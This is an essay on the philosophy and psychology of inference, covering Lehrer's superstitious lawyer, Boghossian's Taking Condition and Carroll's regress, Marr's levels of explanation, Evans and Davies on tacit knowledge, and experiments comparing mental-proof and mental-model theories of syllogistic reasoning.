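The best-known argument on the other side comes from Keith Lehrer, who in 1971 described a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that the client committed seven of them, and everyone believes he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer consults the cards, in which he has absolute faith, and they indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then re-examines the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the same thing, and sees that it is correct. But the murders are so horrible that he badly wants to believe someone has caught the killer of all eight victims. The reasoning alone could not overcome this desire, so he stays convinced only because of the cards.

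Lehrer holds that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, and that the complicated reasoning gives him this knowledge. On his view, if knowledge requires a belief to rest on good reasons, then the lawyer's belief rests on an argument that did not cause it. This has some appeal, since the lawyer understands the argument fully and could explain it.

Goldman reaches the opposite verdict. When he clearly imagines that the cards alone determine the lawyer's belief, it seems wrong to him to say that the lawyer knows. Turri agrees but concedes that he has found no plausible way to argue for this without begging the question.

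Marshall Swain tried to side with Lehrer about basing while keeping a role for causes. He held that a belief can rest on a reason that would have caused it. If the cards had not caused the lawyer's belief and he had held it anyway, his strong desire could not have been blocking the argument, so the argument would have caused the belief. Turri objects with an analogy to baseball. Curt Schilling pitches and his team wins. Pedro Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling had not, but he sat in the clubhouse and made no difference to the result. Tolliver's pendulum was originally another objection to Swain, because the student's belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length if she had held both without measuring the length.

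Keith Korcz's theory allows a belief to rest on a reason in either of two ways. The reason may cause the belief, or the person may judge that the reason is good, provided that the reason and the belief help explain why she judges this. This condition excludes Ezekiel, who got his judgement from the cult leader. Critics find the theory ad hoc because it joins two different relations under one name. Korcz's defenders can answer that people do take account of evidence in both ways, sometimes by simply responding to it and sometimes by reflecting on it.

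Both sides agree that the lawyer got his conclusion from the cards and would have lost it without them. They disagree about whether the argument entitles him to it. So even if Lehrer is right that the lawyer knows by means of the argument, that knowledge is not evidence that the argument led him to the conclusion. His written argument isn't evidence of that either, since it would look the same whether or not it had convinced him.

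### Carroll's tortoise and the Taking Condition

Beliefs can rest on perceptions as well as on other beliefs, whereas a deduction starts from premises. Boghossian asks what inferring a conclusion from premises requires beyond the premises causing it. His Taking Condition says that the thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. He developed it from Frege's remark that inferring is judging something because one is aware of other truths that justify it. A depressive whose thought that he is having fun causes him to think about suffering fails the condition, because he doesn't take the first thought to support the second. As Boghossian notes, the condition does not solve the problem of deviant causal chains, since the taking must itself lead to the conclusion in the right way.

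Boghossian has several arguments for this condition. A person reasons in order to find out what her beliefs support, and he doesn't see how a mere causal process could have this aim. The condition would also explain the difference between deductive and inductive inference. If we point out that a mathematician's premises only make her conclusion probable, she should be worried, because she took them to guarantee it, but a scientist need not be, because he only took his premises to make his conclusion probable. Finally, it seems impossible for an ordinary person to infer Fermat's last theorem straight from the axioms of arithmetic. Boghossian explains this by saying that nobody can take the axioms to support the theorem without relying on a proof.

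McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reply to each argument. They think the aim of inference is more plausibly to find out what is true than to find out what one's beliefs support. They add that people can reason without any view on whether their premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it likely. They also object that Boghossian's account of the Fermat's last theorem case explains one impossibility by another, since we could just as well ask why nobody can take the axioms to support the theorem directly.

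The main difficulty is to explain what taking is. If it is a belief, it leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895 in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Carroll used an argument from Euclid, but the last step about Maria's bulb will do. The tortoise accepts that either the switch is off or the bulb has burned out, and that the switch is not off. He asks why he should accept that the bulb has burned out. Achilles answers that if those two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees, and has Achilles write this down as another premise:

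1. The switch is off or the bulb has burned out.
2. The switch is not off.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, the bulb has burned out.

The tortoise then asks why he should accept the conclusion on the basis of these three premises. Achilles has to add a fourth, that if 1, 2 and 3 are true, the bulb has burned out. Achilles can keep adding premises like this forever, and the tortoise can accept each one without drawing the conclusion.

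If Maria's taking her premises to support her conclusion were a further premise, she would be in the same position. Calling it a background belief instead would assume the notion of basing it was meant to explain, because according to Boghossian, the difference is that a conclusion rests on a premise and doesn't rest on a background belief. The belief would also have to be justified, and it is hard to see how Maria could justify it without first making some logical inferences.

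Boghossian therefore tried to explain taking as following a rule. Someone who follows the rule "answer every email at once" treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it, and someone who follows modus ponens treats the premises as a reason for the conclusion. But applying a rule seems to involve another inference, from seeing that the rule covers the case to concluding that one should act on it. In 2012 he accepted that rule-following cannot be analyzed further.

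Boghossian later became more optimistic. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he holds that in basic cases a thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion because she has a vivid intuition that they do, and an intuition is not an inference. He thinks that taking can guide a thinker in the same way as a general intention. For example, a tennis player who intends to use a backhand whenever the ball comes to her left can act on that intention without reasoning from it each time. In quick, effortless inferences the taking is tacit, like the rules for using a phone once one has learned them. He excludes the "inferences" of machines because we hold their designers, builders or users, not the machines themselves, responsible for how the machines reason.

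### Can there be inference without taking?

In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) thinks a disposition can explain rule-following if it is complex enough. On his account, following a rule means acting on a disposition both to do something and for doing it to seem right. If someone asks for a random number and another person answers 125, there is nothing to check. But if the question was "what is 67 + 58?", the answer 125 seems right relative to the rules of addition, and the person recognises that it might stop seeming right if she checked. Mistakes can seem right too, so incorrect reasoning still counts as reasoning. Broome adds that someone with this disposition already implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion. His account therefore entails the Taking Condition without requiring an extra belief that would start a regress.

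Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, rejects the condition. Suppose a state of mind registers that the premises support the conclusion and controls the inference. If its content is general, such as that modus ponens is always acceptable, the thinker has to recognise that her case falls under it, which takes an inference. If its content is about this particular argument, she would have to infer it from something general, since she can handle endless new arguments. Either way, each inference requires another. If some steps of thought can be rational without such a state, Wright sees no reason why an inference can't be one of them.

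Wright proposes instead that a thinker infers a conclusion from premises when she accepts them, moves to accept the conclusion, and does so for the reason that she accepts them, with no other reasons involved. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge can walk to the kitchen for that reason without thinking it a good reason. She also doesn't need to accept a rule that she should do what she believes will satisfy her desires. If she almost never acted that way, we could no longer say what she believed or desired. He suggests that modus ponens has a similar role in basic inference. Thinkers mostly conform to it because otherwise they would not have the beliefs in question, not because they consult it.

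Wright admits that this is harder to extend to people who regularly commit a fallacy, because nobody has to commit a fallacy to have beliefs. He also does not analyze what it is to accept something for a reason, so his account leaves Davidson's "because" unexplained.

Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, argues that the debate should have started by asking why nobody can infer one thing from another while judging the inference to be bad, at least not without serious irrationality. It would be absurd to say, "My horoscope promises great things, so I will pass the test, but horoscopes are no guide to tests." Broome's account does not explain this, because a claim can seem right to someone who knows better without her being irrational. For example, it can seem right to a mathematician that there are more whole numbers than even numbers. Boghossian and Wright could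 say that it is irrational to follow a rule one considers bad, or to act for a reason one considers bad. Hlobil replies that these facts need explaining just as much, and he does not claim to have an explanation himself.

McHugh and Way agree about the irrationality but deny that it supports the Taking Condition. It is also irrational to believe something while believing there is no reason to believe it, but this does not show that each belief comes with a further belief that there is a reason for it, since every believer would then need infinitely many beliefs. McHugh and Way accept that a person who infers treats her premises as supporting the conclusion, in the sense that what she does would be appropriate only if the premises did support it. She can do this without having any thought about support.

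As McHugh and Way describe Markos Valaris's view, a reasoner making a basic inference takes her premises to support her conclusion by virtue of inferring it from them. This avoids the regress because the taking doesn't have to come before the inference. But the taking then doesn't explain why she drew the conclusion, as the second half of Boghossian's condition requires. *Inference and the taking condition* (2018) also tries to avoid the regress, by treating taking as an aspect of believing and not as a separate belief. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, allows that the condition may be coherent but argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

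Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, try to describe inference without relying on taking. They assume that thoughts have parts arranged somewhat like the words in a sentence. In a bare inferential transition, one thought leads to another because of how their parts are arranged, in accordance with a logical rule built into the mind's architecture. A rule is built in only if the mind produces a thought that fits the rule's output whenever it has one that fits the input, unless something such as a memory limit or brain damage interferes. The mind does not have to represent the rule, so Carroll's tortoise has nothing to add to the list of premises.

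Inferences and associations respond differently to new information. A person who learns that bananas are red will normally stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. A mere association between bananas and yellow weakens only when she repeatedly encounters one without the other, so argument does not change it. The depressive's gloomy thought is plausibly an association, and one could test this by trying to argue him out of the connection.

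Bare transitions need not be conscious. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues in which people saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for 50 milliseconds between two masking images, too briefly for people to be aware of it. This made q easier to process afterwards, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. The difference matches modus ponens and would not be expected from a simple association between p and q. However, making q easier to process does not amount to making people believe it.

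Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also imagine a logician who holds a radical theory on which modus ponens is invalid, but whose mind keeps making the transition anyway. They count this as an inference, and distinguish it from a richer kind in which the thinker is also disposed to endorse the step by thinking "p, therefore q". Boghossian would object that an unexamined transition doesn't make the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly, which he considers essential. That may be a good reason to care about the richer kind, but not to deny that the premises led the logician to her conclusion.

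### What would show that someone followed a deduction?

The theories agree on most ordinary cases. They come apart on the lawyer, the depressive and the logician:

| Account | Lawyer's belief rests on his argument? | Depressive's gloomy thought rests on his having fun? | Logician's conclusion rests on her premises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moser's causal theory | no | no | doubtful |
| McCain's interventions | no | apparently yes | yes |
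| Cognitive traits | no | apparently yes | yes |
| Doxastic theory | yes | no | no |
| Taking Condition | no | no | only if she tacitly takes them to support it |
| Bare transitions | no | no | yes |

On a causal theory, the best way to test whether a belief rests on an argument is to change the reasoner's mind about a premise. Suppose Maria has both heard from her brother and worked through the argument, and she says the argument convinced her. We could persuade her that the switch she looked at controls a different light. If her confidence drops, her belief rested at least partly on the argument. If it doesn't, she may be relying on her brother alone, or each source may be enough without the other. We could instead persuade her that her brother was guessing. But if she still believes that the bulb has burned out, this doesn't prove that her belief rested on the argument all along. She may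 have started to rely on it only when she stopped trusting him, much as Martinez would have pitched if Schilling had not.

If basing manifests a cognitive trait, one would check whether Maria also argues by elimination about other things, such as lost keys or train times. To detect a bare transition, one would check that the pattern holds across subject matter and that reasons can change her mind where mere exposure would not. Neither test requires her to have an opinion about logic.

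A doxastic theorist would give much more weight to what Maria says when asked. If she sincerely judges that the switch and the dark hall are good evidence, that judgement is nearly enough to make them her basis. Boghossian rejects a related proposal, that premises are a thinker's reasons because she would cite them if asked. What she would say cannot make it true that the premises caused her conclusion. Boghossian and Wright both think such an answer is very good evidence of her reasons, and Wright thinks it is often decisive, but experiments in which people sincerely misreport their reasons may limit how far we can rely on it.

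The Taking Condition requires evidence that she saw the support and that seeing it led her to the conclusion. If she inferred her conclusion by elimination and was then convinced that arguing this way is a mistake, she should feel pressure to give up the conclusion or find another reason for it. The lawyer would feel no such pressure on learning of a flaw in his argument, because he would still rely on the cards. When the taking is only tacit, however, it is hard to say what would show that it was absent.

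A person's conclusion can rest on the premises even if the person has not gone through the derivation. Wright raises the case of someone who accepts some premises, learns from someone else that they support a conclusion, and accepts the conclusion on that basis. For example, a student might believe a theorem because she accepts the axioms and her textbook states that they imply it. If she came to doubt an axiom, she might well come to doubt the theorem, just as someone who had worked through the proof would. To tell the two apart, one would have to challenge an intermediate step. Someone who relied on the proof's third lemma should become less confident in the theorem if convinced that the lemma is false, while a student who never read the proof may not even know that the theorem depends on it.

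## Can a derivation explain a mind that never goes through its steps?

A student who believes a theorem because her textbook states it has not gone through the proof. The cyclist in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* likewise rounds a corner without knowing the equations that describe her movements. Scholars still use derivations and systems of rules to explain what such people do, but they mean different things by it. Some use a derivation only to set out a person's reasons in order, and make no claim about events in her head. Others take it to specify what her mind computes, to show which separate causes lie behind her judgements, or to list steps her mind literally carries out.

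### An order without events

The philosopher Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagined a man who moves his arm up and down to pump poisoned water into a house. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is working the pump. He is working the pump to refill the house's water supply, and he is refilling the supply to poison the people inside. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article about the book, points out that someone reasoning from his aim to the means would go through these descriptions in reverse. Philosophers call such reasoning a practical syllogism, after Aristotle. The man's might run:

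1. Killing the people in the house would let better people take power.
2. Refilling their supply with this water would kill them.
3. Working the pump would refill the supply.
4. So he works the pump.

Hardly anyone thinks through lines like these while pumping. Anscombe thought it absurd to write out practical reasoning in full as a description of a person's mental processes. In her view, the lines describe an order among the man's reasons, and that order can exist even if he thinks about football the whole time. Frey (2023) holds that an agent's practical thought gives an action its structure, and that the syllogism displays this structure as a valid argument.

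Anscombe thought practical reasoning was different in kind from proof, so her account doesn't automatically apply to deduction. But one could read Maria's five-line derivation about the bulb in a similar way, as showing which of her beliefs support which others.

The difficulty is that two people may have the same reasons available and act on different ones. Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. He could recite the same four lines as the poisoner. Davidson would say that only the poisoner pumps because it will kill people. Anscombe denied that motives are causes, but she could distinguish the two men in another way. She held that nobody can be doing one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that it won't. If both men learn that a filter removes the poison, the poisoner can no longer claim to be pumping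 in order to kill anyone, but the other man's reason is unaffected. So the order has consequences for what each man could say in other circumstances, even if it involves no particular events.

In a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Daniel Dennett recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But no instruction or stored sentence in the program had that meaning, and the habit came from many parts working together. One could still predict a move by arguing that the program should get its queen out early, that moving a certain pawn would free the queen, and that it should therefore move the pawn.

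Dennett calls this method of prediction the intentional stance. It treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) summarises it as the view that beliefs are theories we use to understand how a creature or a computer works. But the same theory may fit programs that work differently. One program might bring its queen out early because it scores positions by the number of squares its pieces attack. Another might do so because it copied its openings from beginners' games. They would behave differently in an opening where an early queen attacks very few squares.

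Dennett thought the underlying process was relevant. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, he compared the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. He accepted that they searched very differently shaped trees of possible moves. But he denied that they chose moves by entirely different means, because Deep Blue could also recognise some types of continuation that it had already ruled out, and reuse the result.

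### What a mind computes

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr treated this kind of explanation as one of three levels in a full account of an information-processing system. The top level, the computational theory, states what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The next level specifies how the inputs and outputs are represented and the algorithm for getting from one to the other. The lowest level describes the hardware.

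His illustration was a cash register, which adds up prices. To explain why it adds and does not, say, multiply, Marr listed what we expect of a bill:

- A customer who buys nothing pays nothing.
- The order in which the goods reach the till makes no difference to the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference either.
- Buying something and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

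Marr said that these conditions define addition, but they don't fully determine the total. A till that doubled every price would meet all four and charge £4 for two £1 items. To rule it out, one must add that a single item costs its marked price. Even then, the computational theory doesn't specify whether the till uses decimal or binary digits, or whether it contains wheels or chips.

On this approach, a derivation explains why a certain answer is the right output for a certain input. Whoever offers the derivation doesn't claim strong equivalence, which would require the reasoner to use the same algorithm.

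Bayesian models of thinking are the best-known theories of this type. Researchers use Bayes' theorem to derive what someone should believe given certain evidence, and compare this with what people actually believe. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict, for example, how long a man of a given age would live, or how much a film would earn in total given its takings so far. The typical answers were close to those Bayes' theorem gives using real records of lifespans and takings. People overestimated the reigns of pharaohs, which the researchers attributed to a mistaken idea of how long pharaohs usually ruled.

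Two years later, Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that these results are weak evidence of how any individual thinks. They modelled a crowd in which each person remembers only two examples, such as two films, and makes a simple guess from them. This model accounted for the accuracy of the group's answers and fitted their spread better than the Bayesian model did. The Bayesian derivation may therefore describe the group well even if nobody in it has anything like the knowledge it assumes.

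Critics also complain that Bayesian models are too easy to adjust to be falsifiable. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Maria's brother phones to say that the bulb has burned out, and she becomes 80 per cent sure that it has, which is odds of 4 to 1. She reasoned perfectly if she began with even odds and he was four times as likely to say this if it was true as if it was false. She also reasoned perfectly if she began with odds of 1 to 4 and he was sixteen times as likely to say it if it was true. A theorist who chooses both numbers after seeing her answer can fit any answer short of complete certainty.

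Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a broader version of this complaint in 2011. They argued that many Bayesian models were poorly constrained, because researchers ignored data about mental processes and seldom measured the environment the mind was supposed to be adapted to. They compared this work to behaviourism, which also left out mechanisms. Nick Chater and colleagues replied that the extreme position Jones and Love described was largely imaginary, and that Bayesian researchers do study algorithms and brains. Defenders of the approach also say that experiments can refute particular models, though no single experiment could refute the general framework.

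That reply seems right, but only for models whose priors are fixed independently. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took theirs from real records, so people's predictions about pharaohs' reigns could count against their model. They could fairly blame people's mistaken prior if asking people separately about those reigns would reveal the same mistake.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

A theory can correctly describe what a mind computes without settling which of several sets of rules the mind uses. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined Danish boys who learn English at two schools, one using an old-fashioned grammar and the other a modern one. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys end up talking alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, in that they describe it accurately, but each guides only the boys who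 learned it. For Quine, a rule guides someone only if he knows it, can state it, and behaves as he does because of it. Native speakers of English fit both grammars, much as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies, but neither grammar guides them.

Noam Chomsky and his followers thought that native speakers follow certain rules unconsciously, so one of the two grammars could be right and the other wrong. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could decide it. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is the real one would not help, since linguists would not yet know what their own question meant. The evidence would have to come from something speakers do besides accepting sentences as grammatical. Quine suggested looking at which transformations or inferences speakers are willing to make.

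In 1981, Gareth Evans proposed a different kind of evidence, using a toy language that Wright (1986) describes in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project*. Each of the language's 100 sentences combines one of ten predicates (F, G, H and so on) with one of ten names (a, b, c and so on). If a stands for John and F applies to bald things, then Fa is true if and only if John is bald. One theory of this language, T1, has a separate axiom for each sentence. Another, T2, has 21 axioms. Ten state what the names stand for, ten state what the predicates apply to, and one states that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the thing named.

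The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, but Evans held that they imply different causes of a speaker's understanding. According to T1, she has 100 separate underlying states. According to T2, she has 20, one for each word. On T2, her understanding of any sentence involves two of these states, and each state helps to explain her understanding of ten sentences.

Suppose we teach someone the 19 sentences that contain F, a or both. If T2 describes her, she has met every word and should understand the other 81 sentences without being taught them, whereas if T1 describes her, she should have to learn each of the 81 separately. Suppose instead that a fluent speaker has a head injury and loses ten sentences. If T2 describes her, they may well be the ten that contain a particular word. If T1 describes her and the losses are random, the chance that all ten share a name or a predicate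 is 20 divided by the number of ways of choosing ten sentences from 100, or about one in 870 billion.

The same method can apply to inference. Suppose a derivation traces several of someone's beliefs to a single premise. If she loses all of them when she gives up the premise, but keeps her other beliefs, that is evidence that the lost beliefs depended on the premise in her mind as well as in the derivation.

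Wright agrees that data like these would be highly significant, but doubts that they favour T2. A theorist could keep the 100 axioms of T1 and add that a single neural state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains a. This would explain the same data without a separate axiom about what a stands for. Wright also asks why Evans mentions 20 states when T2 has 21 axioms. A speaker with Evans's dispositions for names and predicates can already understand their combinations, so the axiom for combining them has no state of its own, although the derivations need it. In this respect it resembles a rule of inference, which Carroll's tortoise showed cannot simply be one more premise.

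*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (In the Space of Reasons, 2020) explains how Martin Davies refined the test. Davies imagined a speaker who stores the 100 sentence meanings of T1 in a ten-by-ten memory grid. Two types of nutrient feed the grid, and a cell that runs short loses its contents. If the supply fails along a row or column, the speaker loses the meaning of every sentence containing a certain word, as T2 would lead us to expect. But this pattern comes from the nutrient supply, not from the information in the cells.

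Davies therefore looked at revision as well. Suppose the speaker learns from one sentence that the name *a* now stands for Harry instead of John. If she relies on a single piece of information about *a*, her understanding of all ten sentences containing it should change together. If she uses the grid, correcting one cell leaves the other nine unchanged.

Revision can also distinguish T2 from a third theory, T3, which has no general combining axiom but builds a combining rule into each of the ten predicate axioms. Suppose people start to use the sentences as denials, so that Fa means that John is not bald. A listener who hears Fa used this way revises whatever rule she used to combine its two words.

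| Test | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner has met 19 sentences covering every word | understands 19 | understands 100 | understands 100 |
| Speaker forgets what a stands for | has no such state to lose | loses 10 | loses 10 |
| Listener revises the combination in Fa | changes 1 | changes 100 | changes 10 |

A T2 listener who thought only the meaning of F had changed would also revise just ten sentences, so this result alone would not refute T2.

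The blog In the Space of Reasons questions whether patterns of revision are decisive, since some other mechanism might mimic them, as the nutrients mimic patterns of loss. Such a mechanism would have to apply any change in a word's meaning to exactly the sentences that contain the word. If it did this reliably for all sorts of changes, it would be hard to deny that it was using information about the word.

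A further objection is that these states are not beliefs. Wright illustrates Evans's own version of this objection with a belief about poison. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from her family, or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. The state behind the name "a" only helps her understand sentences. In deduction, the objection applies more to rules than to premises. Maria can use her belief about the switch in many ways, but whatever leads her to argue by elimination may have no other effect.

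### Steps that a mind carries out

Fodor, whose book Dennett was reviewing, thought that some mental processes literally consist of steps like those of a derivation. In *States' rights*, Block and Bromberger summarise his view that mental processes are computations defined over representations, and that representations have their effects in these processes. A theorem-proving program that uses resolution is a clear example of a process with such steps, because it stores each result in memory for later steps to use. Each line of the proof it prints can correspond to a state of the computer that helped to cause the next state.

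The philosopher Robert Cummins distinguished satisfying a rule from executing it. The cyclist satisfies the equations for cornering because they correctly relate her speed, lean and path. A computer that simulates a cyclist executes a procedure for solving those equations and produces intermediate results along the way. A machine satisfies the addition function if it displays the sum of the numbers entered, such as 95 for 36 and 59. One way to explain how it does this is to describe a program it executes, such as adding in columns.

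On Cummins's analysis, a system executes a program by satisfying the program's steps in the right order. The system doesn't need a written copy of the program, and it performs its most basic steps because of how it is built. Bare inferential transitions avoid the tortoise's regress in the same way.

Showing that a person does execute a given derivation is harder. Maria would give the same answer whether she went through all five lines about the bulb or had learned through practice to go straight from the three premises to the conclusion. Dennett used his example of a chess program to show, against Fodor, that a description of what a system thinks can be accurate and useful without corresponding to anything the system stores or executes.

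### When the psychological and neural descriptions differ

Suppose Maria's errors and response times suggest that she reasons in two steps, but a neuroscientist finds her brain handling all three premises at once. Evans thought that a satisfactory neurophysiological account would settle what a speaker tacitly knows. Wright thinks this is backwards, because evidence about how people learn and lose sentences would help determine which neurophysiological account to accept. He compares the problem with explaining how pigeons find their way home. One could first write a program that would get a pigeon home using the information its senses provide, and then find out how the bird embodies it. The bird's brain states need not correspond one to one with the program's axioms.

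*Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process* (Moore, 2023) argues that basing is a relation between mental states, and that a belief is never based on a brain process as such. Reasons stand in logical relations to beliefs, and people can normally identify their reasons and revise them by deliberating. Sodium ions entering a neuron have no logical relations, and nobody can find them by introspection. The introspection point is weak by itself, since someone can know that she is drinking water without knowing that she is drinking H2O. Moore still allows that brain processes may realise a person's reasons, or even be identical with them, as long as the reasons cause the belief by virtue of being good reasons for it.

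If that is right, Maria's brain could work in parallel while she thinks in two successive steps, just as a computer chip can perform many operations at once while running a program whose steps come in order. The psychological description would still correctly describe her reasoning, and the neural description would explain how her brain carries it out.

Other neural findings would refute the psychological description. Moore discusses a case in which technicians have wired a volunteer to a machine that can give him beliefs. When he is close to working out where a jigsaw piece goes, they use the machine to make him believe that it goes there. In a variant, they also prevent his own reasoning from having any effect. The volunteer has good reasons for his belief and would sincerely say that he had worked it out. The record of what the machine did to his brain would show that he was wrong, but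 it would not supply different reasons for his belief.

### What would count against each explanation

Someone who reads Maria's derivation as Anscombe read the practical syllogism would test it by how Maria responds to a challenge. Suppose she learns that the switch was off after all and agrees that her argument has collapsed, but still believes, because her brother said so, that the bulb has burned out. Then the derivation does not give the order of her reasons. Dennett's description of the chess program is easier to test, since it would be wrong if the program usually left its queen on its starting square.

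The test of a computational theory in Marr's sense is whether it predicts the reasoner's outputs. A theory on which Maria accepts whatever follows by elimination would be wrong if she regularly rejected such arguments and inattention didn't explain why. Finding that she uses truth tables would not count against the theory.

Evans's kind of theory could be wrong even if the reasoner answered every question correctly. There would be evidence against it if beliefs that supposedly depend on the same premise came and went independently, or if correcting that premise changed only one of them.

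If Maria carries out the derivation step by step, a state representing line 4, "S or B", must occur between her premises and her conclusion and help produce the conclusion. If an experimenter could remove that state without affecting her conclusion, and nothing else was supporting the conclusion, then she didn't carry out the derivation step by step. Nobody can yet remove a single thought from a person's head, though researchers attempt something similar with artificial neural networks. Even if line 4 never occurred, Maria's conclusion could still depend on each of her three premises.

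## What do experiments show about how people reach valid conclusions?

Psychologists cannot remove a thought from someone's head, but they can change a problem, shorten the time people have for it, or ask them what they were thinking. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students arguments such as this one:

1. No cigarettes are inexpensive.
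2. Some addictive things are inexpensive.
3. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

This is a syllogism, an argument whose two premises and conclusion relate three categories. It is valid because the addictive things that are inexpensive cannot be cigarettes. The students had to say whether the conclusion followed. Psychologists disagree about how people who correctly answer yes reach that answer.

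### Four routes to one conclusion

Martin Braine and Lance Rips separately developed theories in which the mind has simple inference rules and chains them into a mental proof. Someone using such rules could start by converting the first premise to "No inexpensive things are cigarettes." At least one addictive thing is inexpensive, by the second premise, so that thing is not a cigarette. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

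Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne hold that people instead imagine situations in which the premises are true. A mental model, in their sense, represents a set by a few imagined members. For the cigarettes, a careful person would build three:

| Model | Imagined things | Conclusion it refutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | two expensive cigarettes that are not addictive, two inexpensive addictive things | none yet; it suggests that no addictive things are cigarettes |
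| 2 | as in model 1, but one of the cigarettes is addictive | no addictive things are cigarettes |
| 3 | as in model 1, but both cigarettes are addictive | some cigarettes are not addictive |

The inexpensive addictive things are not cigarettes in any of the three models, so the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is valid. Someone who stops at the second model may wrongly conclude that some cigarettes are not addictive. Johnson-Laird works through a logically equivalent pair of premises by the same method in *Logical Thinking*. The method needs no rules of inference, only the principle that an inference is valid if it has no counterexample.

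Other theories involve neither proofs nor counterexamples. According to the atmosphere hypothesis, which dates from the 1930s, people choose a negative conclusion if either premise is negative and a conclusion with "some" if either premise contains "some". Here that gives the right form, "some are not", but it doesn't determine whether to conclude that some addictive things are not cigarettes or that some cigarettes are not addictive.

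Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford proposed a more detailed set of short cuts, based on how informative each premise is (described in Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012, *Theories of the Syllogism*). Most pairs of categories don't overlap, so a premise beginning with "no" usually carries little information. A person following these short cuts copies the form of the less informative premise and makes its subject the subject of the conclusion if possible. From the two premises about cigarettes, she would conclude that no cigarettes are addictive. Her second choice would be that some cigarettes are not addictive, but neither conclusion follows from the premises.

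Finally, anyone who knows that alcohol is addictive can agree that some addictive things are not cigarettes without reading the premises at all.

A student who says yes to the original argument may therefore have constructed a proof, searched for counterexamples, matched the form of the premises or consulted her beliefs. To tell these methods apart, experimenters need problems on which the methods lead to different answers, mistakes or levels of difficulty.

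### Rules against models

If people construct mental proofs, an inference should become harder and slower as the proof gets longer or needs rules that are harder to retrieve. If they use models, the same should happen as the number of models grows. The theories differ more clearly about mistakes. On Rips's theory, people go wrong when they fail to find or apply a rule, but this doesn't determine which wrong conclusion they draw. On the model theory, they should tend to draw conclusions that are true in the first model they build.

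Both theories can explain one of the best-known findings about which inferences people find difficult. The psychologist Jonathan Evans's textbook chapter, also called *Deductive Reasoning*, pools 11 studies with 457 participants. When people are told that if the letter on a card is B then the number is 3, and that the letter is B, nearly all of them accept that the number is 3. When they are told instead that the number is not 3, only about 60 per cent accept that the letter is not B, an inference called modus tollens. Rule theorists propose that the mind has no rule for modus tollens, so people have to suppose that the letter is B, derive that the number is 3, notice the contradiction and withdraw the supposition. Model theorists propose that people at first imagine only a card with a B and a 3, and have to fill in the other possibilities before they can answer.

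Changing the order of the premises is a more informative test of how people reach a valid conclusion. In a 1999 review of deductive reasoning, Johnson-Laird reports that Vittorio Girotto and colleagues made modus tollens easier by giving people the negative premise first. The proof is the same in either order. On the model theory, however, someone who starts by imagining a card without a 3, and then reads that a card with a B has a 3, is more likely to think of the cases in which the letter is not B.

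Rips and Braine had their own evidence. Braine's group asked people without training in logic to rate the difficulty of many inferences. The researchers used the ratings to estimate how hard each proposed rule was to use, and the combined estimates predicted the rating of each inference well. Johnson-Laird's group counted the models that each inference required, and these counts correlated with the ratings equally well without any estimates from the data. Inferences that need long proofs also tend to need many models, so a good fit for either theory is weak evidence against the other.

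Rips asked people to judge whether given conclusions followed from premises, and his theory fitted their judgements. It also accounted for how long people took to understand written proofs and which lines they remembered. They remembered lines from the same part of a proof as the premises better than lines that depended on a supposition. These results are good evidence about how people read a given proof, but finding a proof may involve different steps.

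Rips tested arguments of the same form as the one about Maria's dark hall, in which either the switch is off or the bulb has burned out, and each would leave the hall dark. He compared them with arguments that had "and" in place of "or". The model theory implies that "and" should be easier, because it leaves only one possibility to imagine, but Rips found no difference. Johnson-Laird's review cites later work by Juan García Madruga and colleagues, who attributed this to a ceiling effect, meaning that both versions were too easy for a difference to show. When they asked people to draw their own conclusions instead of judging given ones, "and" was easier, as the model theory predicts. So people may well reason by cases on one task and not on another, even with the same premises.

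Byrne and Johnson-Laird designed a sharper comparison, using descriptions of objects on a table. A problem with the same structure as theirs runs:

1. The knife is on the right of the spoon.
2. The plate is on the left of the spoon.
3. The fork is in front of the plate.
4. The cup is in front of the spoon.

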